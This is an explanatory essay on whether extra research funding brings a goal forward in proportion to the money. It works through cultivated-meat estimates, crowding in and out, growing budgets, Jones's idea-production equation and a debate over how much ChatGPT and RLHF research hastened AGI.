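# Does extra research funding bring a result forward in proportion to the money spent?

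## What the proportional rule says and what it takes for granted

People who give money to research often want to know how much sooner their gift will make it succeed. One common method divides the gift by the field's yearly budget. If the field spends €100 million a year, an extra €100 million brings its goal one year closer, €1 million brings it about four days closer, and a single euro brings it a hundred-millionth of a year closer. The *proportional rule* is the assumption that extra money x, given to a field that spends F a year, brings the result forward by x/F years.

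Stijn Bruers (2020), in *The extreme cost-effectiveness of cell-based meat R&D*, applied the rule to meat grown from animal cells, now usually called cultivated meat. He worked in powers of ten. Humans breed and kill about 10¹¹ (100 billion) land vertebrates a year, a number he held constant. He put world spending on cell-based meat at 10⁸ euros a year, picturing 100 companies and university groups with ten employees each, at €100,000 per employee. He assumed that other people would go on paying that sum every year until the meat could compete on price, so that one extra euro moves the date by 10⁻⁸ years. And he gave cell-based meat a one in ten chance of ending animal farming or, what comes to the same in the arithmetic, a guaranteed tenth of the meat market. The multiplication is then

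10¹¹ animals a year × 1/10 × 10⁻⁸ years per euro = 100 animals per euro.

Counting fish raises the result to 1,000 animals per euro. Without fish, it is 100 farm animals, and at a tenth of a tonne of carbon dioxide per animal, the same euro avoids ten tonnes. Bruers compared the 100 farm animals with an estimate of about ten per euro for the top-rated charities of Animal Charity Evaluators, and concluded that the research was roughly ten times as effective. Plant-based meat received about ten times as much investment, so a euro spent there would do a tenth as much if the odds of success were equal.

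Bruers calls his three factors scale, solvability and neglectedness, following *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The framework defines the factors so that their product is the good done per extra person or dollar. Bruers changed the definition of solvability. In the original, it is the fraction of a problem that doubling resources would solve, which allows for new money achieving less than earlier money. In his version, it is the chance of success, and only the 10⁻⁸ links money to time.

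### The derivation

Suppose a goal needs a fixed total W of spending and the field spends F a year. The goal arrives after T = W/F years. A one-off gift of x leaves the other funders W − x to pay, which takes them (W − x)/F years, so the goal arrives x/F years sooner.

The *standard case* is an invented example that will recur. A field spends €100 million a year and needs €1 billion to reach its goal, so the goal is ten years away. The field then receives a one-off gift of €10 million. Its other funders now have to pay only €990 million, which takes them 9.9 years, so the gift brings the goal forward by a tenth of a year, or 36.5 days. Whether the field spends the gift in the first month or at €2 million a year for five years, the other funders pay €10 million less, as long as the whole gift goes into the work before the goal is reached.

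The answer doesn't depend on W. If the goal had needed €10 billion and been a century away, the gift would still have saved 36.5 days. ABlank, a commenter on Bruers's post, took this for a mistake. ABlank argued that a sensible funder compares what a project yields with what it costs to complete, whereas a funder who followed Bruers's reasoning would give to whichever project currently receives the least, even if finishing it cost far more.

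For example, suppose project A is the standard case, and project B promises the same yearly benefit but needs €10 billion and receives €50 million a year, so it is 200 years from completion. A gift of €10 million would bring A forward by 36.5 days and B by 73 days. Under the rule, the gift should therefore go to B, even though B costs ten times as much and won't help anyone for two centuries.

Another commenter, Thomas Sepulchre, defended the result by arguing that other people will pay for both projects whatever the donor does, so the donor can only change the dates. Total cost determines how long each project takes but not how far a given sum moves its end date, and 73 days of a benefit are worth more than 36.5 days of the same benefit. ABlank largely accepted this. The objection had assumed a donor who pays for the whole project, whereas cell-based meat would cost billions, much of it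 from people the donor could not coordinate with. ABlank then considered a donor with a yearly income to give away. If the income is too small to change which of two projects finishes first, the donor should still compare benefit per euro of yearly funding. If it is large enough to change the order, total cost matters too, because the years spent finishing one project delay the donor's help to the other.

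Total cost also returns if later benefits count for less than earlier ones. Sepulchre let each year of waiting multiply the value of a benefit by a factor τ slightly below 1. For a project that yields U a year once it is complete, the gain from a small gift becomes

U × (x/F) × τ^(W/F).

The last term shrinks as the wait W/F grows. With τ at 0.99, a benefit ten years off keeps 90 per cent of its value and a benefit 200 years off keeps 13 per cent. The 36.5 days on project A are then worth 33 present days and the 73 days on project B about ten, so the recommendation switches from B to A. The proportional rule therefore works without an estimate of the total cost only if someone cares equally about all future years, or if the goal is near enough that discounting makes little difference. Bruers claimed that both conditions held. He gave future animal suffering the same weight as present suffering.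 He conceded that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide now is better than avoiding a tonne later, but he expected the meat to be on the market within ten years.

As discussed in the same thread, a donor can't tell from a shorter forecast alone how much time a gift will save, because that depends on why the forecast is shorter. Suppose the standard case is five years from its goal instead of ten. If that is because the work costs only €500 million, the gift still saves 36.5 days, but if it is because the field now spends €200 million a year, the gift saves 18 days.

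### Speed and dates

The sentence "an extra €100 million brings the goal one year closer" combines two claims that people often confuse. The first, which the derivation assumes, is that the speed of progress is proportional to spending. The second, that the date the goal is reached changes linearly with the yearly budget, is false even when the first is exactly true.

The difference shows up with a standing increase, a rise in the yearly budget that lasts until the field reaches its goal. If the yearly budget in the standard case doubles from €100 million to €200 million, the field works twice as fast and finishes in five years instead of ten. It has then spent an extra €500 million to save five years, which is still one year saved for each extra €100 million. Someone who reads the rule carelessly will count ten years of extra money, subtract ten years, and conclude that the goal should arrive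 at once. That counts five years of extra money that the field never spends, because it has already finished.

| Yearly budget | Years to the goal | Years saved | Extra money spent by arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| €110 million | 9.1 | 0.9 | €91 million |
| €200 million | 5 | 5 | €500 million |
| €300 million | 3.3 | 6.7 | €667 million |
| €500 million | 2 | 8 | €800 million |
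| €1 billion | 1 | 9 | €900 million |

In general, if a standing increase of y cuts the wait to T′ = W/(F + y), the years saved are y × T′ / F, where y × T′ is the total extra money the field has spent by the end. The time saved is therefore proportional to the extra money spent. It is not proportional to the increase in the yearly budget, because each further increase of the same size saves less time. For example, the first extra €100 million a year saves five years and the next saves 1.7.

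That flattening comes from dividing a fixed amount of work by a rising speed, and it would appear even if every new researcher were as productive as the last. Diminishing returns are different, and would mean that doubling the budget less than doubles the speed. When the commenter Jamie Harris asked Bruers whether his model assumed that the hundred-millionth dollar was as good as the first, Bruers agreed that it had no diminishing returns and said he expected none in the short run, "when so much need to be researched". But he added that falling neglectedness accounted for them, since a rise in other people's funding to $1 billion would cut the value of a gift tenfold. This confuses diminishing returns with the flattening. In the larger field a euro buys as much research as before, but it saves less time because the field now spends ten times as much on a year's worth of research. The formula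 separately assumes that the billionth dollar buys as much research as the first.

The rule gives absurd answers when the extra sum is large enough. In the standard case, an extra €1 billion would remove all ten remaining years, so the technology would exist on the day the money arrived. An extra €2 billion would mean it had arrived ten years ago. The second result simply misapplies the formula, since funding cannot save more time than remains, and Bruers noted that his own calculation would fail if less than a year were left. The first result is a more serious problem, because the formula includes no minimum time for the research. By the same reasoning, a budget of €36.5 billion a year would finish the work in ten days, but cells take time to grow, laboratories have to find and train staff, and many experiments cannot begin until others have ended. The formula also sets no limit on the size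 of gift it applies to. An extra €10 million raises one year's budget by a tenth, which most fields could probably absorb. An extra €1 billion raises it to eleven times its size, and somewhere between the two the rule stops being realistic.

### Marginal and average effects

The average effect of research money is total results divided by total spending. The marginal effect is what the next euro achieves. In the standard case, the field's yearly budget is €100 million, so the average is by definition one year of progress per €100 million. Under the proportional rule, the marginal effect equals this average.

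Bruers reasoned that if the world spent nothing on cell-based meat this year, it would arrive a year later, so an extra euro must bring it forward by 10⁻⁸ years. The premise is hard to dispute, because a field that shuts down for a year loses about a year, or more if its teams scatter. But a shutdown removes both money and working time, while a gift adds only money. In some models, even a partial cut in research causes a less than proportional delay. In Gan's (2026) model of competing AI companies, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, slower research delays arrival "less than in proportion". Halving the share of computing power that goes to research extends development from 18 months to 22, whereas the proportional rule would give 36.

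His post also gives a "higher estimate", which is a pure average, the whole expected benefit divided by the whole cost. He assumed that the research would take 100 years, that only a tenth of the yearly €100 million was a true cost (consumers would eventually repay the rest), and that without cell-based meat people would farm animals for another 10,000 years. The result was 100,000 animals per euro, a thousand times his first figure. This estimate counts a share in the end of animal farming as the effect of each euro, whereas the first counts only bringing that end slightly closer. Only the first is relevant to a donor if other funding would have completed the research anyway. The second is closer to the situation of a donor without whom nobody would do the work.

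Evidence on the value of research funding usually comes as averages. Holden Karnofsky (2014), in *Returns to Life Sciences Funding*, searched the economic literature on medical research and found no work that estimated the value of the marginal dollar. He noted that his own rough figure for cancer research, about $2,800 per year of life gained, was also an average. Much of the proportional rule's appeal is that it lets people use an average when they need a marginal figure.

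An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a one per cent change in another causes. Under the proportional rule, the elasticity of speed to spending, which growth economists write as λ (lambda), is exactly 1. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, used that value in a toy calculation of the returns to research. In that calculation, world research spending of $2 trillion a year produces productivity growth of 1 per cent a year, so an extra $20 billion, or one per cent more, raises that year's growth to 1.01 per cent. Open Philanthropy's fuller calculation used an elasticity of 0.75 because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so the marginal dollar was taken to achieve 75 per cent of what the average dollar achieves.

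Max Dalton, who modelled medical research on diseases of poor countries for the Global Priorities Project, used a lower elasticity, which he defined as how much the volume of research changes when the volume of funding changes. He found hardly any data on it and assumed 0.35. He reasoned that doubling every input, including trained people and willingness to do the work, ought to double the output, so doubling the money alone must do less. In the standard case, a 10 per cent higher budget for one year then raises that year's speed by about 3.4 per cent, and the gift saves 12 days instead of 36.5.

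Most gifts are small, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so doubling a small gift saves about twice the time. This supports only part of the rule, which also says that the time saved is x/F. With Dalton's elasticity, the time saved by a small gift is still nearly proportional to its size, but it is about a third of x/F.

### Why people use it, and when they may

The rule needs one number, the field's current spending, which one can often look up or guess to within a factor of a few. It doesn't require the total cost of reaching the goal, which nobody knows in advance for cheap cultivated meat or a malaria vaccine. It gives the same answer whether the goal is ten or fifty years off, so its user doesn't need to settle on a forecast. It also correctly implies that a given sum makes more difference in a small field than in a large one. For a calculation in powers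 of ten, like Bruers's, an elasticity of 0.75 would not change the result, and even 0.35 would move it by only half a power of ten.

The proportional rule is a fair approximation when the gift is small compared with the field's yearly budget, that budget is steady, and other funders don't react to the gift. The field also needs good projects waiting for money, trained people free to take them on, and work that divides into many parts that can run side by side. A long programme of screening thousands of compounds, in which each extra machine tests its share, comes close to meeting these conditions, unlike a single clinical trial that must follow its patients for five years.

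The assumptions behind the formula are these:

1. The goal needs a fixed total of work, and a fixed sum of money pays for it.
2. The speed of the work is proportional to the money, at every level of spending.
3. Other funders go on spending the same amount each year, whether or not the extra money arrives.
4. Money turns into research without delay.
5. The field reaches its goal in the end, with or without the gift.

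Cultivated meat now provides a rough check on several of them. In his comments, Bruers forecast ten years at €100 million a year, which implies a total cost of about €1 billion, as in the standard case. The money came much faster. Companies in the sector raised $1.3 billion in 2021, $917 million in 2022, $230 million in 2023 and $139 million in 2024, according to AgFunderNews' *There are no silver bullets to fill funding gaps in cultivated meat*. They raised $73.9 million in 2025, according to the *2026 State of the Industry report* from the Good Food Institute (GFI), a non-profit that promotes alternatives to animal protein. The five-year total was about $2.7 billion, more than twice the implied cost.

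Costs did fall, with several companies reporting growth medium, the liquid that feeds the cells, at $0.20 a litre or less, down over 99 per cent in a few years. Yet FoodNavigator's *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (July 2026) reported only that price parity with ordinary meat "may be on the horizon". The work may always have needed more than €1 billion. Or the field may have grown too quickly in 2021 to use the money well, or spent much of it on factories and approvals instead of research. The funding totals are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply, and GFI itself calls funding alone "an unreliable proxy for progress".

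A fixed total W also requires that work already paid for remains available, but such work can be lost. When the start-up SCiFi Foods closed, its beef cell lines could have been lost. GFI acquired eight of them and, with Tufts University, made them available to other researchers. GFI thinks this may save millions in repeated development.

Eventual success looks less certain than it did in 2020. The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026) reported in November that investment had dried up, and blamed high costs, slow regulation, wary consumers and the difficulty of production at scale. Bruers allowed for failure with his one in ten, but he treated those odds as fixed, so a gift could change the date of success but not the chance of it. That may leave out the larger effect. By his figures, a gift of €10 million spares a billion animals by moving the date. If people would otherwise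 farm animals for another 10,000 years, as his higher estimate supposed, a gift that raised the chance of success by one in a million would also spare a billion. A gift might plausibly do that in a field short of money, but the proportional rule doesn't account for that effect.

The assumption of a constant budget held up worst. Under the formula, $10 million saves just under three days at 2021 spending but 49 days at 2025 spending. A donor using the rule in 2021 would have had to choose a value for F, and that year's value was a poor guide even to the next two years. The choice matters because an early gift ultimately replaces the last money the field would have spent, so the time saved depends on the budget just before the goal is reached.

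## Growing budgets and the reactions of other funders

Research budgets rarely stay level for ten years. Suppose that speed is still exactly proportional to money, but that other funders' yearly spending F(t) changes over time until the goal arrives at time T. The gift still replaces the last x of their money. If it is small, they would have spent that last x at the rate of the arrival year, F(T). Therefore

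time saved ≈ x / F(T).

The proportional rule is the special case in which the budget on arrival equals the budget today.

### Growth that follows the calendar

Suppose the budget in the standard case grows at a continuous rate of 20 per cent a year (22 per cent from one year to the next), and would grow just as fast if the research went badly, perhaps because a government has committed itself to a schedule. For the goal to remain ten years away, reaching it must now cost €3.19 billion instead of €1 billion. In year ten the budget is €100 million × e², or about €739 million. The €10 million gift then saves 10/739 of a year, or 4.9 days, instead of 36.5 days, because by then the field does as much research in 4.9 days as it does today in 36.5.

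When the budget is growing, the time saved also depends on the goal's total cost, W, which the rule could previously ignore. With a continuous growth rate g, the budget when the goal is reached is F(0) + gW, so a more expensive goal means a larger final budget and less time saved. If the goal still costs only €1 billion, the field reaches it in 5.5 years, when its budget is €300 million, and the gift saves 12 days.

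The timing of the gift makes no difference here, as long as the field spends the money before it reaches the goal. A gift of €10 million in year nine saves the same 4.9 days as one today. A donor who can invest the money at 5 per cent would do better to wait, because nine years of interest would raise the saving to 7.7 days.

Some published estimates of the value of research make the same assumption about later budgets. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has estimated how much a little extra research today would raise people's future incomes, "holding fixed the amount of R&D conducted at later times". The estimate concerns incomes rather than an arrival date, but it also assumes that today's research does not change how much others spend later.

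### Growth that follows progress

Budgets can also grow because the research is going well. Suppose that other funders respond to every euro of completed work by adding 20 cents to the field's yearly budget. If the budget starts at €100 million a year, it reaches €739 million a year by year ten, and spending totals €3.19 billion. This is the same spending as under the government schedule, so a reader could not tell from the accounts alone why the budget grew.

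The gift, however, now does much more. It takes the field at once to a stage that it would otherwise have reached 36.5 days later. Other funders respond to that stage by paying what they would have paid 36.5 days later, and so every later step, including the last, also comes 36.5 days early. The time saved is x/F(0), as in the proportional rule. (The exact figure is about 36 days, because the budget rises slightly during those first weeks.)

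The first €10 million of extra work raises the yearly budget by €2 million, which pays for more work, which attracts more money. By the tenth year, the gift has led to €74 million of extra work, of which other funders paid for €64 million. Dividing €74 million by the final budget of €739 million a year gives an advance of a tenth of a year. So x/F(T) still holds, provided x includes all the money the gift has attracted.

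When the budget is growing, a later gift saves less time. By year nine the budget is €605 million, and a gift of €10 million then saves only six days.

In a real field, both causes probably contribute. If b is the part of the growth rate that comes from the calendar, and the rest comes from progress, then

time saved ≈ (x / F(0)) × e^(−bT).

For the standard case with 20 per cent growth, the results are:

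| Growth from the calendar | Growth from progress | Days saved by €10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 36.5 |
| 5% | 15% | 22.1 |
| 10% | 10% | 13.4 |
| 15% | 5% | 8.1 |
| 20% | 0% | 4.9 |

The answer therefore differs by a factor of more than seven depending on the cause of growth. This factor rises with the growth rate and the distance to the goal, and would be 55 for a goal 20 years away.

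A donor can look for signs of which cause matters most. If budgets in unrelated fields rise and fall together, interest rates or general government spending are probably responsible. If a failed trial leaves next year's budget unchanged, funders are following a plan. A rush of money after a successful demonstration suggests that they are responding to results. The best evidence would come from a field that received extra money for reasons unrelated to its prospects, because a donor could then see whether the resulting progress attracted other funders.

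Progress in cultivated meat seems to have done little to attract money. Investment collapsed after 2021 even though the cost of growth medium had fallen steeply. Investors may have been watching something else, such as the price of the finished meat. Funders can respond only to progress they notice, so a gift for groundwork that investors never see might bring the result forward by no more than x/F(T), even in a field where a good demonstration would attract a lot of money.

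### Crowding out and crowding in

Other funders may react to a gift before it has produced any results. *Crowding out* means that they give less in response, and *crowding in* means that they give more. If each extra euro changes other funders' spending by c euros, a gift of x adds (1 + c) × x to the field's funding. At c = −1, other funders withdraw a euro for every euro given, and the gift saves no time. The withdrawn money usually goes to another project, which the donor has in effect funded instead.

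Measuring c is difficult because a promising field attracts all kinds of funders at once, which looks like crowding in even if none of them is responding to the others. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) dealt with this by using predicted changes in defence research budgets, which are less likely to reflect how promising an industry looks. They studied industries across the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and firms in France. On average, a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research in the same industry or firm by 5 to 6 per cent. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries.

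*Fact of the Week* (2021), from the American technology think tank ITIF, uses a later draft of the study to give the result in money rather than percentages. An extra dollar of defence research led to almost 52 cents of private research in the United States, while an extra euro in France led to only 10 cents. With a constant budget, the American multiplier of 1.52 would raise the time saved in the standard case from 36.5 days to 55, and the French one would raise it to 40. These multipliers may be too high for a charitable gift, since a defence ministry often buys what its contractors develop. They also measure spending, some of which may go on higher pay for the same scientists.

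Percentages can make crowding in look larger than it is. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, followed 3,460 science departments or similar units at 266 American universities from 2010 to 2014. A 1 per cent rise in federal research money was associated with rises of 0.47 per cent in industry money, 0.41 per cent in non-profit money and 0.22 per cent in state and local money. But the federal government paid for 63 per cent of academic research and each of the other three sources paid for only 5 or 6 per cent, so an extra federal dollar was associated with only about ten cents from all three together. The federal money may not have caused even that. Lanahan and her colleagues did not claim to have shown causation, and all three estimates failed a standard test of the method's assumptions.

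The evidence on cuts in public funding is better. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied researchers at 22 American universities. They compared those whose narrow fields had suffered a temporary fall of at least 40 per cent in federal funding with those whose fields had not. In fields that received any private money, the affected researchers' private funding rose by 29 per cent. Their total funding still fell by 14 per cent.

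Private funders replaced some of the lost money, so they might withdraw some if federal money came back. The amounts were probably small. In an earlier version of the study, which the National Bureau of Economic Research summarised in *Are Federal and Private Research Funding Substitutes?*, private money made up 11 per cent of researchers' funding and federal money 82 per cent. With that share, a 29 per cent rise in private funding replaces about 3 per cent of researchers' total funding.

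The replacement money also paid for different work. Babina and colleagues found that after the cuts, researchers published about 15 per cent fewer papers, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more cited. The researchers' chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents tended to be of lower quality and more often belonged to private companies. If a donor's goal depends on open basic research, a euro from a company may not make up for a lost euro from the government, and a multiplier based only on euros won't reflect the difference.

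Over a longer period, foundation funding has moved in the opposite direction to government funding. The National Academies' *The Endless Frontier* (2020) reports that philanthropies cut back their support as American science grew after the Second World War, because they thought the federal government was better suited to the job. *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how philanthropy has more recently made up for a significant part of the shortfall left by almost flat federal spending on basic and applied research. Both changes are consistent with crowding out, although new technology fortunes would have increased giving to science in any case.

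Other funders' response to a cut can be limited, as it has been to the cuts and delays in American federal science funding since January 2025. Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly 80 per cent of responding philanthropies were changing their grants or considering it. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation spent more than $210 million on science in 2025, including $55 million set aside for about 400 postdoctoral researchers. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, which gives away $11 million a year, found $800,000 for 11 scientists whose funding had stopped or stalled. Harvey Fineberg, the Moore Foundation's retired president, said that foundations and other non-profits could fill small gaps in funding but not large ones. They pay for only about 15 per cent of basic and applied research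 at American universities and research institutes.

The size of a funding change relative to other funders' budgets is therefore a reasonable guide to how much of it they will offset. A government that cuts a large programme can expect foundations to replace only a little of it. A donor who offers €1 million to a small laboratory has more reason to worry about displacing other money, because a single foundation could have been planning to give the same amount and may now send it elsewhere. None of these studies measured how other funders respond to a gift of this kind.

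### How much time was ChatGPT's success worth?

In early 2023, two people used numbers to argue over several of these premises. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Critics in AI safety held that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that its commercial effect was still small, that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered to their business.

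Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. ChatGPT was then about two months old, and he attributed most of its success to RLHF. He argued that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He also doubted that someone else would soon have done the same, because the only other company working on capabilities with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same staff.

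Christiano thought that ChatGPT had impressed people because it was easy to use and because they had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought they would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared, so he refused to count the $10 billion as money that would otherwise never have come. He also objected that if every important decision at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were given credit in this way, the total would be far more than the investment that existed. He suggested asking instead how many dollars had come earlier, and how much earlier.

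Habryka then estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. Christiano, who had been thinking of a much narrower total, accepted that ChatGPT might have raised this broader one by 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed that such a rise would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka's guess for ChatGPT was 8 to 16 weeks.

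Under the proportional rule, a one-year funding increase of 2 to 5 per cent brings a result forward by about 1 to 2.6 weeks. If the increase is sustained, the time saved depends on how far away the result is, which the table assumes to be ten years.

| Estimate | Weeks saved |
|---|---|
| Proportional rule, 2–5% more for one year | 1 to 2.6 |
| Christiano, 2–5% more for one year | under 1 |
| Proportional rule, 2–5% more for ten years | 10 to 25 |
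| Christiano, 2–5% more in total investment | 1 to 2 |
| Habryka, ChatGPT's $10 billion | 8 to 16 |

Christiano's estimates were below the rule in both cases, and by about a factor of ten for the lasting rise. He said they depended on how fast investment was growing, how much of that growth came from outside the field, how quickly returns diminished and how much skilled people mattered. This section covers the first two, which could account for most of the gap. If investment doubles every year whatever happens, nearly all the money arrives in the last few years before the goal. A lasting rise of 2 to 5 per cent then saves only 1.5 to 3.7 weeks, even if every dollar is as productive as the last.

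His objection also implies that moving money forward may save no time at all. Suppose ChatGPT caused investors to spend $10 billion in 2023 that they would otherwise have spent in 2024, and AGI arrives after both dates. Total spending by then is the same, so x is zero, and the earlier money saves time only if the earlier progress attracts more money. Christiano's post contains a related argument about deliberate delay. He expected that if people held back spending on AI now, it would grow faster later from the lower starting point, which would cancel much of the delay.

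Habryka changed the value of x by counting each extra dollar as three to five, because he thought the $10 billion would go much more directly into AGI research than most AI investment did. Applied to the rule's one-year figures, that gives 3 to 13 weeks. His own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he also thought the new money would probably lead to further increases in total investment (crowding in) and had a small chance of a much larger effect on the race between companies. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing an estimate that it had reached 100 million monthly users.

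Both men were guessing, and neither gave a calculation for his number of weeks. Another commenter disputed the total they had settled on. He or she doubted that the large technology companies could use so much money so quickly, and suggested about $50 billion between them for 2023. Ten billion dollars is a fifth of that. If spending rises by a fifth for one year, the proportional rule gives ten weeks, which is within Habryka's range without any of his adjustments.

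## Diminishing returns to research effort

Christiano gave diminishing returns as one reason why his estimates fell below the proportional rule. The calculations so far have left them out by assuming that doubling the money doubles the speed. A standard equation in growth economics drops this assumption and separates two effects: researchers who work at the same time may duplicate one another's work, and a field may become harder as it advances. Duplication directly reduces the time that a gift saves, but growing difficulty does not.

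### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Others have since applied it to single technologies, including computer hardware, agriculture and medicine. In its simplest form,

speed of progress = constant × (research effort)^λ × (knowledge so far)^φ.

Research effort is the number of researchers, or research spending adjusted for what researchers cost. Knowledge is an index of how good the technology is, such as the number of transistors that fit on a chip.

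The exponent λ is the elasticity of research speed with respect to the number of people working at once, and the proportional rule assumes it is 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the speed by only 41 per cent, and doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes" and usually attribute it to duplication, because laboratories that can't see each other's unpublished results will run some of the same experiments. The loss depends on how many people work at once, so spreading the same amount of work over a longer period would reduce it. λ can exceed 1 if a field needs a critical mass of people before they can specialise.

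The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones. If φ is above 0, past discoveries make research faster, as microscopes did for biology. If φ is below 0, each new discovery takes longer because researchers have already made the easy ones, an effect economists call "fishing out".

If φ is below 1, keeping technology growing by the same percentage each year takes ever more research effort, even if existing knowledge helps researchers. For example, if φ is 0.5 and knowledge quadruples, each researcher makes progress twice as fast. But the stock of knowledge is four times as large, so the same number of researchers produces half the percentage growth.

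The two exponents determine the return to research, r = λ/(1 − φ). When effort and technology both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. If research effort were permanently 1 per cent higher, technology would eventually be r per cent better than it would otherwise have been.

The best-known evidence on r comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with its results across industries, products and firms. It found that effort was rising substantially while output per researcher was falling sharply. Sustaining Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

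For the American economy as a whole, knowledge can be measured by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that it grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different method and obtained about 0.32, with φ at −2.1. With Bloom and colleagues' values, an economy that has doubled its productivity needs 8.6 times its original research effort to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

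Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the study, asked why a comparison of researcher numbers with percentage growth should be the benchmark for "harder". Output per researcher fell steeply whether output is measured as percentage growth or as absolute gains. Over those 66 years, research effort rose more than 25-fold, while the absolute annual gain in productivity rose only about 2.5-fold.

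Bloom and colleagues obtained the figure of 0.32 by assuming that λ is 1, and at λ = 1 the gift saves the full 36.5 days of the standard case. A donor who multiplied 36.5 days by 0.32 would wrongly conclude that the gift saves 12 days.

### The effect on dates

To get from speeds to dates, Erdil and colleagues solve Jones's equation for the knowledge a field gains between two moments. If A₀ is the knowledge the field has today and A₁ is the knowledge it needs, then for any φ other than 1

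A₁^(1−φ) − A₀^(1−φ) = constant × (1 − φ) × the sum over time of F(t)^λ.

The left-hand side depends only on the field's starting point and its goal, so the field reaches its goal when the sum of F(t)^λ reaches a fixed total. This total replaces the fixed sum of money W in the proportional rule, and the two are the same when λ = 1.

With a constant budget F, each year adds F^λ to the sum. A small gift x adds λ × F^(λ−1) × x. Dividing the gift's contribution by a year's contribution gives

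time saved ≈ λx/F.

In the standard case, a gift of €10 million saves 18 days at λ = 0.5 and seven days at λ = 0.2.

With diminishing returns, unlike under the proportional rule, the time saved depends on how fast the field spends the gift. At λ = 0.5, the gift saves 18.2 days if the field spends it over ten years and 17.8 days if it spends it in one. The saving falls to 14.7 days if the field spends the gift in a month, in which it would normally spend €8.3 million, and to about 10 days if it spends it in a week. A donor who expects duplication should therefore let a small field spend a large gift slowly.

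A low λ changes the result much more for standing increases. The table shows the years needed in the standard case to reach the goal, which would take ten years without the increase.

| Yearly budget | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €110 million | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| €200 million | 5.0 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| €500 million | 2.0 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| €1 billion | 1.0 | 3.2 | 6.3 |

Doubling the budget at λ = 0.5 saves 2.9 years for an extra €707 million, whereas at λ = 1 it saves five years for an extra €500 million. At λ = 0.5, the total cost of reaching the goal also rises with speed, from €1 billion at the original budget to €1.4 billion at twice that budget and €3.2 billion at ten times.

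### Why φ drops out

The time saved, λx/F, does not depend on φ. For example, three fields might each have a budget of €100 million a year, need to double the quality of their technology, and currently improve it by a tenth of today's level per year. In the field with φ = 0, the speed stays the same and the goal is ten years away, as in the standard case. In the field with φ = 1, progress accelerates and the goal is 6.9 years away. In the field with φ = −2.1, the value for the American economy, progress slows and the goal is 24.4 years away. At λ = 0.5, a gift of €10 million brings the goal forward by 18 days in all three fields.

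The gift puts each field where it would otherwise have been 18 days later. The remaining steps take as long as they would have without the gift, however hard they are, so each field finishes 18 days earlier.

A late gift also saves 18 days. When the slowing field nears its goal, it progresses at less than a quarter of its original speed, so €10 million buys less than a quarter as much new knowledge as it would today. But without the gift, the field would also take more than four times as long as it would today to gain the same amount of knowledge, so the two effects cancel out.

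The finding that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore not in itself a reason to think that a marginal euro saves less time. A given sum does save less time in chip research today than in the 1970s, because the industry now employs 18 times as many researchers, but F already includes that increase. A donor who divides by today's budget and then deducts more because chips have become harder to improve counts the same difficulty twice.

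φ does matter if the donor cares about how good a technology will be in a particular year. In the three fields, suppose the donor asks how much the gift will have improved the technology ten years from now. The answer is 18 days of progress at the speed the field has by then. That is about 1.4 per cent of today's level with φ = 1, 0.5 per cent with φ = 0 and 0.2 per cent with φ = −2.1. Coefficient Giving's estimate of how research raises future incomes is a calculation of this kind, so it needs a value for φ.

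φ also changes how far away the goal is, which matters to a donor who discounts later benefits or gives to a field whose budget grows by the calendar. Funders are also more likely to give up on a goal 24 years away than on one seven years away.

### Diminishing returns in a growing field

When the budget in the standard case grew with calendar time at 20 per cent a year, the saving fell from 36.5 days to 4.9, because it depended on the budget when the result arrived, F(T). Diminishing returns with λ = 0.5 raise the saving to 6.7 days, although one might expect them to reduce it further.

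At λ = 0.5, the gift pays for only 18 days of work at today's pace, half as much as under the proportional rule. But diminishing returns also apply to everyone else's money. By year ten the budget is 7.4 times as large, but the field works only 2.7 times as fast, so it needs 6.7 days to do the work that the gift paid for.

In general, a gift that the field spends now saves

(x / F(T)) × λ × (F(T)/F(0))^(1−λ).

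Everything after the first bracket is the correction for diminishing returns. At λ = 0.5, this correction exceeds 1 once the budget has more than quadrupled, and diminishing returns then increase the saving. At λ = 0.2, the budget has to grow about 7.5-fold before they do.

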